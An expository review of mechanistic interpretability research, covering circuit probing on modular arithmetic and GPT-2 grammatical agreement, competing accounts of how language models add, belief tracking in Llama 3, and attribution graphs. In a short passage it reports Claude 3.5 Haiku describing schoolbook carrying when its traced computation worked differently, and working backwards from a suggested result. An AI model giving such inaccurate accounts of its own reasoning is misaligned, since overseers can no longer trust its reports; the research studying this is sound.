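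The model's small size makes the ablations easier to interpret, because there is little room for a second copy of the variable. Only the MLP block comes after the attention block, and it can't retrieve information from other positions. A model trained on one task also has no unrelated abilities that removing a circuit might damage. With just two tasks, the model's circuits already overlapped.

Other methods, including Boundless DAS, could also confirm the result because these tasks have a complete causal graph. Nanda and colleagues were cautious about extending such results, noting that their model solves its task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work.

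### What is untidy even here

The circuits for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ are so large that they must share at least 6.8% of the attention block's parameters. Removing either circuit therefore removes part of the other. It also removes more than half of the block, which might well ruin the model regardless of what the removed parameters computed. Lepori and colleagues describe a comparison with random removals only for GPT-2, so there is no baseline for judging the damage to the arithmetic models.

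The search for $b^2$ gives a concrete reason to worry, because the circuit it found failed the decoding test, yet removing it ruined the model just as removing the $a^2$ circuit did. Lepori and colleagues reasonably set the ablation result aside because of the failed test, but their conclusion then depends on the decoding test. That test was easy to interpret only because they could calculate that a circuit that merely passes on the number would score 50%. Without that calculation, a score of 54.9% across 57 possible values would have looked like a considerable success.

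The ablations therefore add little in these models. The evidence that the $a^2$ circuit matters comes mainly from the swaps, the part of the evidence that needs a complete causal graph. The empty circuits need similar care, because Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing can show that a model performs a computation but cannot yet show that it doesn't. The absence of $a+b$ is believable because the swaps and the transfer test agree.

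The search also can't distinguish between variables that sort the inputs into the same groups, because it uses labels only to decide which inputs belong together. Squaring groups 2 with 111 and 3 with 110, but so do the distance of $a$ from 0 around the circle of 113 numbers and the cosine of an angle $wa$. A high score for $a^2$ therefore shows that the block treats $a$ and $-a$ alike, which is enough to reject the route through $a+b$, but not that the block contains anything like a squared number. Boundless DAS has the same limit, because its swaps also depend only on the group.

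### Which algorithm does modular addition use?

Researchers have continued to dispute the algorithm even for plain addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and reported that small changes in design led to different algorithms. They used the name Clock for the procedure Nanda and colleagues had found, because it adds angles as one adds hours on a clock face. When they replaced the attention pattern with a constant one, the network seemed to use a different procedure, which they called Pizza.

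A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

so it lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends on the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends on the difference. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are different. The constant-attention network had just this weakness. Its scores for correct answers varied with $a-b$, and the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs once Zhong and colleagues had isolated a single circle, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network made up for the weakness by running several circles in parallel. One circle alone gave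 32.8% accuracy, and three gave 91.4%.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion.

Two later papers, with several authors in common, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network picks the candidate that all the sets share. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that, before the MLP's nonlinear step, the supposed Clock network had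 the same disc-shaped pattern of activity as the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their proof assumes that neurons follow a simple formula, which their experiments support for the first layer.

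Part of this disagreement is about how much two networks may differ and still count as running the same algorithm, and more data won't settle that. Another part is about what the neurons compute, which anyone can check because the networks are small enough to test on every input. Circuit probing avoids much of the dispute because it tests only whether a block groups its inputs by some variable, not how the block does it.

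Modular multiplication illustrates a drawback of the narrower question. Earlier analyses had found that networks trained on it use every frequency at once, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent disorder to how the numbers were described mathematically. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Describing the numbers by their exponents reveals that the networks use a few clean frequencies, much as networks trained on addition do.

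Circuit probing could not have revealed this. Each number has its own exponent, so labelling the inputs by exponent groups them exactly as labelling them by number does, and the search would return the same result for both labels.

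## What did circuit probing find in GPT-2?

After the arithmetic models, Lepori and colleagues applied circuit probing to GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). They looked for two variables that English grammar requires: the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which the verb must match, and the number of a reflexive pronoun's referent, the noun the pronoun refers back to. For example, "the consultants injured themselves" is grammatical, but "the consultants injured herself" is not.

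### The test sentences

Lepori and colleagues generated sentence openings from templates that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen published in 2018. Each opening stops just before a verb or pronoun and contains one distractor, a noun that is neither that verb's subject nor that pronoun's referent. For instance, "the consultant that the skaters like" should continue with "is", and "the consultants that the parents loved doubted" should continue with "themselves".

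The tests used new openings with one distractor and harder ones with two, such as "the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate". The search had not used any two-distractor openings, so damage to performance on them would suggest that the circuit handles more than one sentence pattern.

The model succeeds on an opening if it gives the right word a higher score than the wrong one. For verbs, the choice is between "is" and "are". For reflexives, Lepori and colleagues compared "themselves" with "himself" and with "herself", and the models were more accurate with the masculine pronoun. As a control, the researchers removed same-sized random sets of neurons.

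They also searched separately for a circuit that computes whether a noun is singular or plural, at that noun's own position. The table shows where removing the circuit did the most damage. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 6 is the seventh.

| Variable | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject, just before the verb | Attention, layer 6 | No clear block; small drops at attention layers 7 and 18 |
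| Number of the referent, just before the pronoun | Attention, layer 6 | Attention, layer 7 |
| Number of a noun, at the noun itself | MLP, layer 0 | MLP, layers 0 and 1 |

### Layer 6 of GPT-2 Small

Removing the layer 6 circuits made GPT-2 Small worse at both phenomena, with one distractor and with two, while removing random sets did not. Lepori and colleagues call the drop substantial but don't give a figure in the text. Other blocks showed the same pattern less strongly.

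The paper also lists the model's 15 most likely next tokens for two openings, before and after removing the agreement circuit. For "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" and "are" above "was". Without the circuit, it ranked "was" and "is" above "were", and "are" was no longer in the top 15. For "The book from the executives", removing the circuit shifted the predictions from "was" and "is" to "were" and "are".

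In both cases, the damaged model seems to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, as one would expect if it had lost the subject's number but kept the distractor's. Most of the other likely tokens stayed the same, so the removal evidently hadn't broken the model as a whole. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show more about what went wrong than an accuracy score does.

The decoding results are harder to interpret. Circuits in most attention blocks could sort the openings by number, but circuits in MLP blocks could do this well only after layer 6. Because an MLP block can't get information from other positions, Lepori and colleagues infer that the number first becomes available at the last position in layer 6.

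Their linear probes complicate this inference because they decoded the number almost perfectly from early layers on in both models. Some form of the information must therefore have reached the last position well before layer 6. It may have been too faint for the MLP neurons to respond to, in which case layer 6 might strengthen the information rather than bring it to that position. The probes can't locate the computation because they score equally well at nearly every layer.

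Studies using other methods on GPT-2 Small offer little support for the layer 6 finding. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured each attention head's effect when the subject's number changed. Heads in the upper-middle layers, which could include layer 6, had most of the effect. However, some helped agreement and others hurt it, with no consistent trend across sentence structures.

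Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, replaced each head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and found the strongest head in layer 11, the last layer. This is weak evidence against the layer 6 result, because the prompts were very simple ("Alice" versus "Alice and Bob") and the circuit that Africa built for plural subjects was right only 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the full model. The two results could both be right if layer 6 brings in the subject's number and layer 11 uses it to choose the verb.

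### The number of a single noun

To match a verb to its subject, a model must first represent whether nouns are singular or plural. Lepori and colleagues used openings such as "the farmer near the parents" and searched for a circuit that computes the number of the last noun, "parents", at that noun's position. They then removed the circuit and tested whether the model still made the verb agree with the subject, "farmer". If the circuit extracts number from nouns in general, the model should no longer be able to do this, even though the search never used the subject's number as a label.

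Removing the circuit from the layer 0 MLP in GPT-2 Small or the layer 1 MLP in GPT-2 Medium reduced agreement nearly to chance, while random removals from either MLP did little harm. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the circuit from the layer 0 MLP was also very damaging, but random removals hurt more there than in layer 1, so the damage is less specific to the circuit.

The early MLPs are a plausible place for this step, but almost any damage there could be serious. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied agreement in Pythia-1B, an open research model with about a billion parameters. They found that ablating the layer 0 MLP at the subject was "globally destructive", so they left that block out of their agreement circuit, though they still suspect that it constructs the number feature. They ablated the whole block, whereas Lepori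 and colleagues removed only part of it and compared the damage with random removals. Even so, a circuit in this block could carry much more information about a noun than its number, and losing any of that information might disrupt the choice of verb.

### No agreement circuit in GPT-2 Medium

In GPT-2 Medium, the search for the subject's number failed. Removing the circuit from any one block had only a small effect, most visible in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the number redundantly. They don't report removing the circuits from both layers at once, which would have tested this idea directly. The search might also have picked the wrong neurons.

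The failure did not show up in the decoding results. As in the smaller model, MLP circuits got better at sorting the openings by number in the middle layers, this time after layer 7. Decoding alone would have suggested that the two models handle agreement in much the same way.

Circuit probing cannot yet show that a computation is absent, so Lepori and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-2 Medium lacks the variable. For the same reason, they advise against relying on circuit probing alone to check a model for social biases. If a search found no circuit for a person's gender, for example, the model might still use gender.

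### How strong is the evidence for layer 6?

The random removals show that the layer 6 attention block can lose that many neurons without harm, but they don't show that the circuit is special because of grammatical number. Lepori and colleagues drew the random sets only from neurons outside the circuit, so they compared neurons the search had kept with neurons it had rejected. If the search tends to keep influential neurons whatever the labels are, removing its circuits would do more damage than random removals even with meaningless labels. The arithmetic experiments give some reason to suspect this, because removing the failed circuit for $b^2$ also ruined the model's performance.

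To check this, one could repeat the search with shuffled labels and remove the neurons it keeps. If that hurt agreement as much as removing the real circuit did, the original result would not be evidence about grammatical number. Lepori and colleagues report no such control for GPT-2. They also don't report running the search on an untrained copy of the model, which would show how well a mask can sort the openings without anything the model learned in training.

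These controls matter more here than in the arithmetic models because the sorting task is much easier. Grammatical number has only two values, and it is usually visible in the noun itself ("parents" ends in "s"). The attention block also has more neurons to select from, 3,072 compared with 512 in the one-layer models. Because the openings come from templates, the test set probably reuses nouns from the training set. A mask might therefore group the openings based on individual words, without isolating a general computation of number.

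In related work, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports shuffling the labels for its probes ten times across three model seeds, and accuracy stayed at the baseline each time.

Lepori and colleagues also singled out layer 6 because it had the largest drop among the 24 blocks they searched, and the largest of many measurements tends to be an overestimate. It is reassuring that the same block had the largest drop for both phenomena and that the damage extended to openings with two distractors.

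Even if the circuit is real, it may track the first noun instead of the subject. The first noun is the subject in every agreement example that Lepori and colleagues print, including those with two distractors. The reflexive openings are better because some of them put the referent after the first noun. In "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the pronoun that comes next refers to "pilot".

Circuit probing can't yet swap one value of a variable for another, so all the causal evidence from GPT-2 comes from damaging the model. A swap can show more, as Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. They replaced one attention head's output with its output for the same sentence with the opposite subject number. This moved the model's preference between the verb forms 68% of the way to its value for the other sentence. Swapping a single direction within the head's output worked just as well, while swapping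 the rest of the output had almost no effect. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) also reports a head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number in a single direction.

### Two circuits for number

For both variables, circuit probing found a circuit in the layer 6 attention block of GPT-2 Small, but the two circuits shared few neurons. Lepori and colleagues found this surprising, since both circuits are supposed to compute whether a noun is singular or plural. The circuits were more alike at the level of attention heads, where the same three of the block's twelve heads appeared most important in both.

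The model might really compute the two variables separately. The word before a reflexive pronoun is a verb whose subject is the referent, while the word before the main verb may be the distractor or a verb with a different subject. Finding the right noun could therefore take different neurons in the two cases. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, which makes this more believable.

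Alternatively, many different masks might group the openings almost equally well, and the search might have settled on different ones. Repeating each search on different halves of the data would help test this. If two circuits for the same variable also had few neurons in common, the small overlap between the subject and referent circuits would mean very little. Lepori and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't report testing subject-verb agreement after removing the reflexive circuit, although they ran the equivalent test on their two-task arithmetic model.

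Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did repeat their searches, using a method other than circuit probing on seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they picked the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they searched two halves of the data for the same phenomenon separately, 63 to 95% of the units were the same. The overlap fell to about 1% when they randomly relabelled grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical".

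With this baseline, different kinds of agreement still share units. Categories such as subject-verb and reflexive agreement overlapped by 15 to 23%, compared with 6 to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. However, the sharing may not be entirely grammatical, since units that responded to harmless vocabulary changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

This makes it harder to treat separate circuits as a general fact about how language models handle number, but it doesn't directly contradict the result in GPT-2 Small. A unit that reacts to a grammatical error doesn't necessarily compute number, and the smallest of the seven models was more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Small.

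### Later uses of the method

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used circuit probing on a model larger than GPT-2 Medium. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuit probing as one of the newer methods for automating circuit discovery but presents no new application.

The only later application of circuit probing seems to be on a smaller model. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model has 104,000 parameters, fewer than even the one-layer arithmetic models. They estimated how much weight it gave each type of character and used those weights to score the two groups in a scenario. The variable they probed for was which group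 scored higher.

In the second layer's MLP, the search kept 45 of 256 neurons, and their output predicted the variable with 95.1% accuracy. Removing them lowered the model's agreement with the scores only slightly, from 92.1% to 90.8%. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so the circuit did contribute something. But always choosing the more common answer would give 77.7% agreement, and the circuit accounted for only about 8% of the model's advantage over that baseline.

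The high decoding accuracy isn't surprising, because Goel and colleagues derived the variable from the model's own preferences and it nearly always matched the model's final answer. A late block usually contains information about that answer. Goel and colleagues say circuit probing can find the neurons that "causally implement" the model's moral hierarchy, which is a strong claim given that the model mostly works without those neurons.

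Mask training itself probably doesn't explain the lack of larger applications. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes training masks on language models with over a billion parameters, using continuous sparsification, the same method that circuit probing uses to turn a soft mask into a hard one. Those masks covered nearly all of a model's weights at once, and the search looked for a part of the model that could predict the next token from the current token alone. In models of various sizes, the match with these simple predictions stopped improving at about 10 million active parameters. Researchers can therefore train such masks in models several times larger than GPT-2 Medium, but this search used the model's final predictions and did not test for an intermediate variable.

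## What have circuit studies found in larger models?

The evidence about models larger than GPT-2 Medium comes from methods other than circuit probing, so it applies to circuit probing only by inference. Addition is a good place to start because the task is close to that of the one-layer models, and the main difference is the model. A pretrained language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else. Researchers know the right answer to every sum, but they can't assume that the model has a single procedure for finding it.

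### How pretrained models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models with six to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. To find the components that matter, they replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its activation on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the answer to that prompt. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer.

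Nikankin and colleagues then kept this circuit and set every other component to its average over the arithmetic prompts. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component averaged. Faithfulness here depends on the right answer's logit (the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) as a fraction of the highest logit. It is therefore not the share of sums the circuit gets right, and a circuit that ranks the right answer a close second can still score well.

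About 200 MLP neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and these small increases add up. They call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a single algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

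The researchers defined the types of heuristic by looking at the plots, and a program then matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. To test whether the types meant anything, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that the heuristic should help with, and generally by less on other prompts. They also switched off neurons from several heuristics relevant to a given prompt, which did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant heuristics. This comparison is a better control than the random removals in GPT-2, because both sets contain neurons important for arithmetic.

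The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, the opposite of what one would expect if the model lacked the necessary rules. The neurons pushed only slightly less towards the right answer on the failed prompts.

These results suggest that if a researcher labelled each prompt by whether its first number is even, circuit probing might well find a circuit for that variable. Removing the circuit would probably lower accuracy only somewhat, because other heuristics would still favour the right answer. A modest drop in accuracy, like the ones in GPT-2 Medium, could therefore occur even when the model really uses the variable.

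### Helices and clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at much the same models and reached a different conclusion. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent a single number, and found that the activation for a number $a$ is close to

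$$h_a \approx C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\top},$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period places the numbers on a circle. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on the circle with period 2, the even numbers share one. The first term adds a straight line, which stretches a circle into a helix.

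To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one. They then measured how much the right answer's logit rose. For comparison, they also tried inserting the real activation, and inserting only its component along the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

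| Task | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solving $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the nine-term helix recovers 86% of the real activation's effect, more than the nine main directions do. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having enough parameters to fit. Lepori and colleagues did not report a similar control, with shuffled labels, for GPT-2. The helix does worse than the nine directions on the last three tasks in the table, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

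Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues described in a one-layer model. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later blocks turn it into an answer. For 36 + 59, on the circle with period 10, 36 would give six tenths of a turn and 59 another nine tenths, ending at the position for 5.

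Several interventions support this division of labour. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 1% of its neurons are enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those neurons' inputs with values from fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. They suspect that the model does this with the trigonometric identity for adding angles. This step distinguishes the Clock from the rival Pizza procedure in one-layer models, so calling the larger model's method a Clock goes beyond what the experiments show. Finding a helix for $a+b$ late in the model doesn't show that it uses the Clock either, because any model that adds correctly has to represent the sum somewhere, and a collection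 of heuristics could also produce that representation.

### Where the accounts conflict

The two papers largely agree about where addition happens. Both point to a few attention heads that move the numbers and to a small fraction of the neurons in the later MLP blocks. But they describe those neurons differently. A neuron that responds to every tenth number is a last-digit heuristic in one account and a wave with period 10 in the other.

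The main evidence for the two accounts also comes from different models. Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied Llama 3 8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly studied GPT-J because its MLP blocks are simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix for $a+b$ has less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models, and they accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mixtures are common in language models, with general mechanisms existing alongside simpler heuristics instead of replacing them.

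In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also found a mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They traced how internal features influence one another on individual prompts. On 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is the nearest number ending in 5, which is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The traced paths don't do this, so asking a model for its algorithm can't replace examining its internal computation.

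The last-digit path resembles a heuristic because it relies on remembered pairs of digits, but it also fits the circle with period 10. The rough estimate fits the straight line or the circle with period 100. Circuit probing would not distinguish the three accounts, because all of them involve the last digit of the sum and would be compatible with finding a circuit for it.

### The same sums in words

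Researchers can predict some of a model's behaviour without resolving this dispute. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared how 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, handle sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for sums in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", but 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

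For each format, de Varda and colleagues compared a model's answer to a problem with its answer to the same problem with plus and minus exchanged. They selected the 1% of MLP units that most influenced which of these two answers the model preferred. They estimated each unit's influence from gradients, which takes much less computation than resampling units one by one. Because the method compares the model's own answers, it doesn't require an answer key and works even in formats where the model is usually wrong.

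The digit and word circuits overlapped most in English and least in Italian, and accuracy followed the same order. In English, the shared units made up 0.145 of all units in either circuit. About a quarter of each circuit's units therefore belonged to the other, compared with 1% for two random sets of that size. Models with more overlap tended to do better in English ($r = 0.75$) and Spanish ($r = 0.58$), but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. There were only 13 models, and some of the correlation could reflect stronger models scoring higher on both measures.

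The results for individual problems are harder to explain that way because they compare answers from the same model. When a problem written in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. It did better on problems that engaged the circuit strongly, but could still fail. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the link by resampling the circuit's units. In Llama 3.1 8B, use of the circuit predicted correct answers at least as well as trained probes did and added information beyond the model's uncertainty, although uncertainty was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian.

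The method only requires a researcher to know which format the model handles well. But de Varda and colleagues say that shared units do not show which algorithm the units carry out. The overlap also gives no reason to prefer heuristics to helices as an explanation of how the model does arithmetic. The overlap is useful for predicting when arithmetic will fail to carry over to a new format, which is a different aim from testing whether a model computes a particular variable.

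### From sums to stories

Circuit research reached a 70-billion-parameter model as early as 2023. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla picks the letter that matches the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it arrives at that answer. Standard methods still worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks. Some heads seemed to identify the right option by its place in the list, but this explained only part of the heads' behavior when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

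*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of how a model does a task other than arithmetic. The task is to keep track of what the characters in a story believe. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 70B and also report results for models with 14 and 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Bob knows only what is in the bottle, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup.

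The story and instructions completely determine Bob's belief, so this is a known-graph task, unlike the question of what the model itself believes. Prakash and colleagues wrote their own stories because they needed to change one fact at a time, which was often impossible with an existing set of more natural stories. In one of those, opening a gate releases water and causes a flood, so the rest of the story would make no sense if the gate stayed closed.

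Prakash and colleagues wrote out a full causal graph before looking for its variables. In their hypothesis, the model first tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle next to beer's own tag. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their tags reach the last position. Attention matches these copies to the tags stored at "beer" and retrieves the tag for "first drink". The model then uses this tag to look up the word "beer". They call each of these retrievals a lookback, which works like following a reference to where a program stored something.

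They tested the steps by copying activations between stories. In one test, the original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and its answer was "coffee". The other story had different drinks, and its answer was the first one, "tea". If the activation at the last position holds only the tag for "first drink", copying it from the other story into the original should produce "beer". If it already holds the word, copying it should produce "tea". The model consistently answered "beer" when they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they copied from layers after 56.

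"Beer" was not the right answer to either story, so this result supports the hypothesis much more strongly than a drop in accuracy would. Because there are far fewer possible answers here than in arithmetic modulo 113, a disturbed model might name the wrong drink by accident. But it is unlikely to do so consistently over 80 pairs of stories, and even less likely to switch to "tea" at later layers.

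The hypothesis also predicts that swapping the tags at the characters and containers should not stop the model from finding the right drink, because the stored copies and the copies in the question should change together. If the activations at the drinks are also held fixed, the copies should no longer match and the answer should flip. Prakash and colleagues found this flip in layers 20 to 34 when they held the drinks' activations fixed, and no consistent flip when they did not.

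### How its masks differ from circuit probing

Prakash and colleagues also learned masks to find the part of an activation that carries each variable. They collected 500 activations, broke them into perpendicular directions, and trained a mask to select some of those directions while leaving the model's weights frozen. If $W$ projects an activation onto the selected directions, the edited activation is

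$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\,h_o,$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original story, $h_c$ comes from the other one and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The edit replaces the selected part and keeps the rest. As in circuit probing, training penalises large masks. The masks needed only 80 training examples, and the experiments on the 70-billion-parameter model ran on two large GPUs.

This is the closest thing so far to circuit probing in a large language model, but Prakash and colleagues trained the mask on the word the model should produce after the edit, rather than on labels for the variable. They could work out that word only because they had a full causal graph. This makes their method more like Boundless DAS than circuit probing. Its success shows that learned masks can work on frozen models of this size, but not that a mask trained on labels for one variable would find the right circuit.

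A researcher could still try circuit probing on these stories, using "first character" and "second character" as labels, but thinking of those labels would be the harder part. Prakash and colleagues knew about ordering tags from earlier research on how models link names to properties. Someone who started from the task alone would more likely choose the drink that Bob believes is in the bottle as the label, and probing the last position might then reveal only the final lookup.

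The account becomes less certain when the characters can see each other. Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" should change Bob's belief about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues located another lookback that has this effect, but they couldn't establish what information it retrieves because, with only two characters, several possibilities predict the same answer. They suspect the lookback retrieves the tag of the character being watched. Blocking attention to earlier sentences gave results consistent with that idea but did not prove it.

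### Tracing a prompt without a hypothesis

Attribution graphs start from a prompt instead of a hypothesis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that imitates their outputs with many features, only a few of which are active on any one prompt. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons, so a researcher can often label one "Texas", for example, after seeing which texts activate it.

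The graph shows how strongly each active feature directly affects the others and the possible next tokens. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making these graphs, the graphs also contain error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. To check a graph, researchers change a feature's value in the model and see whether the output changes as predicted.

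Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a word that could end the second line were active before it began that line. Suppressing those features made the model end the line with a different word. Anthropic's blog post about this research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, also describes a case where the model worked backwards from a suggested result to find steps that would lead to it.

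These are impressive results for prompts without a prepared causal graph. But Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the published examples come from those successes. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why a head attends to one word and not another. Where an error node has a large effect, part of the computation is missing from the graph.

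Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, object that a substitute may not compute its answers the way the model it imitates does. They therefore search the model itself for the connections that matter on a single prompt. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which has 386,713 connections between its components. The prompts were questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. On astronomy questions, a standard search needed about 100,000 connections before it did better than choosing them at random.

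Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase of a prompt sometimes worked when a search on the original failed. They used this to design a search that compares several candidate circuits. On average, it recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question while keeping only 1.3% of the connections, where 100% means that the circuit favours the right option as strongly as the full model does. The search needs a list of options with the right one marked, and a corrupted version of the question without its key information. It returns a list of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, but not what those connections compute. If the question were about a patient's leg pain, a doctor couldn't tell from the list whether the model used the right symptoms.

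### Model size or a specified task?

The studies vary widely in the size of their models and in how much the researchers had to supply.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What the researchers supplied | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Barez, on exam questions | 1 billion | Right option and a corrupted question | What the connections compute |
| De Varda and colleagues | 0.6 to 32 billion | The format the model handles well | The algorithm |
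| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 6 to 8 billion | Right answers and a form for the number code | How two helices become one |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 6 to 70 billion | Right answers and types of heuristic | Why the model fails on some sums |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 70 billion | The right option | How the heads handle unusual labels |
| Prakash and colleagues | 14 to 405 billion | A full causal graph | What one of the lookbacks retrieves |
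| Lindsey and colleagues | Not published | A prompt | About three quarters of prompts |

Researchers did not need a small model to succeed. Prakash and colleagues gave the most detailed account of the steps in a computation using some of the largest models, while Wu and Barez, who used one of the smallest, learned which connections mattered but not what they did. Larger models even helped with the stories, because researchers can only study how a model solves a task if it solves it reliably. Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models, and only the three they went on to study scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom.

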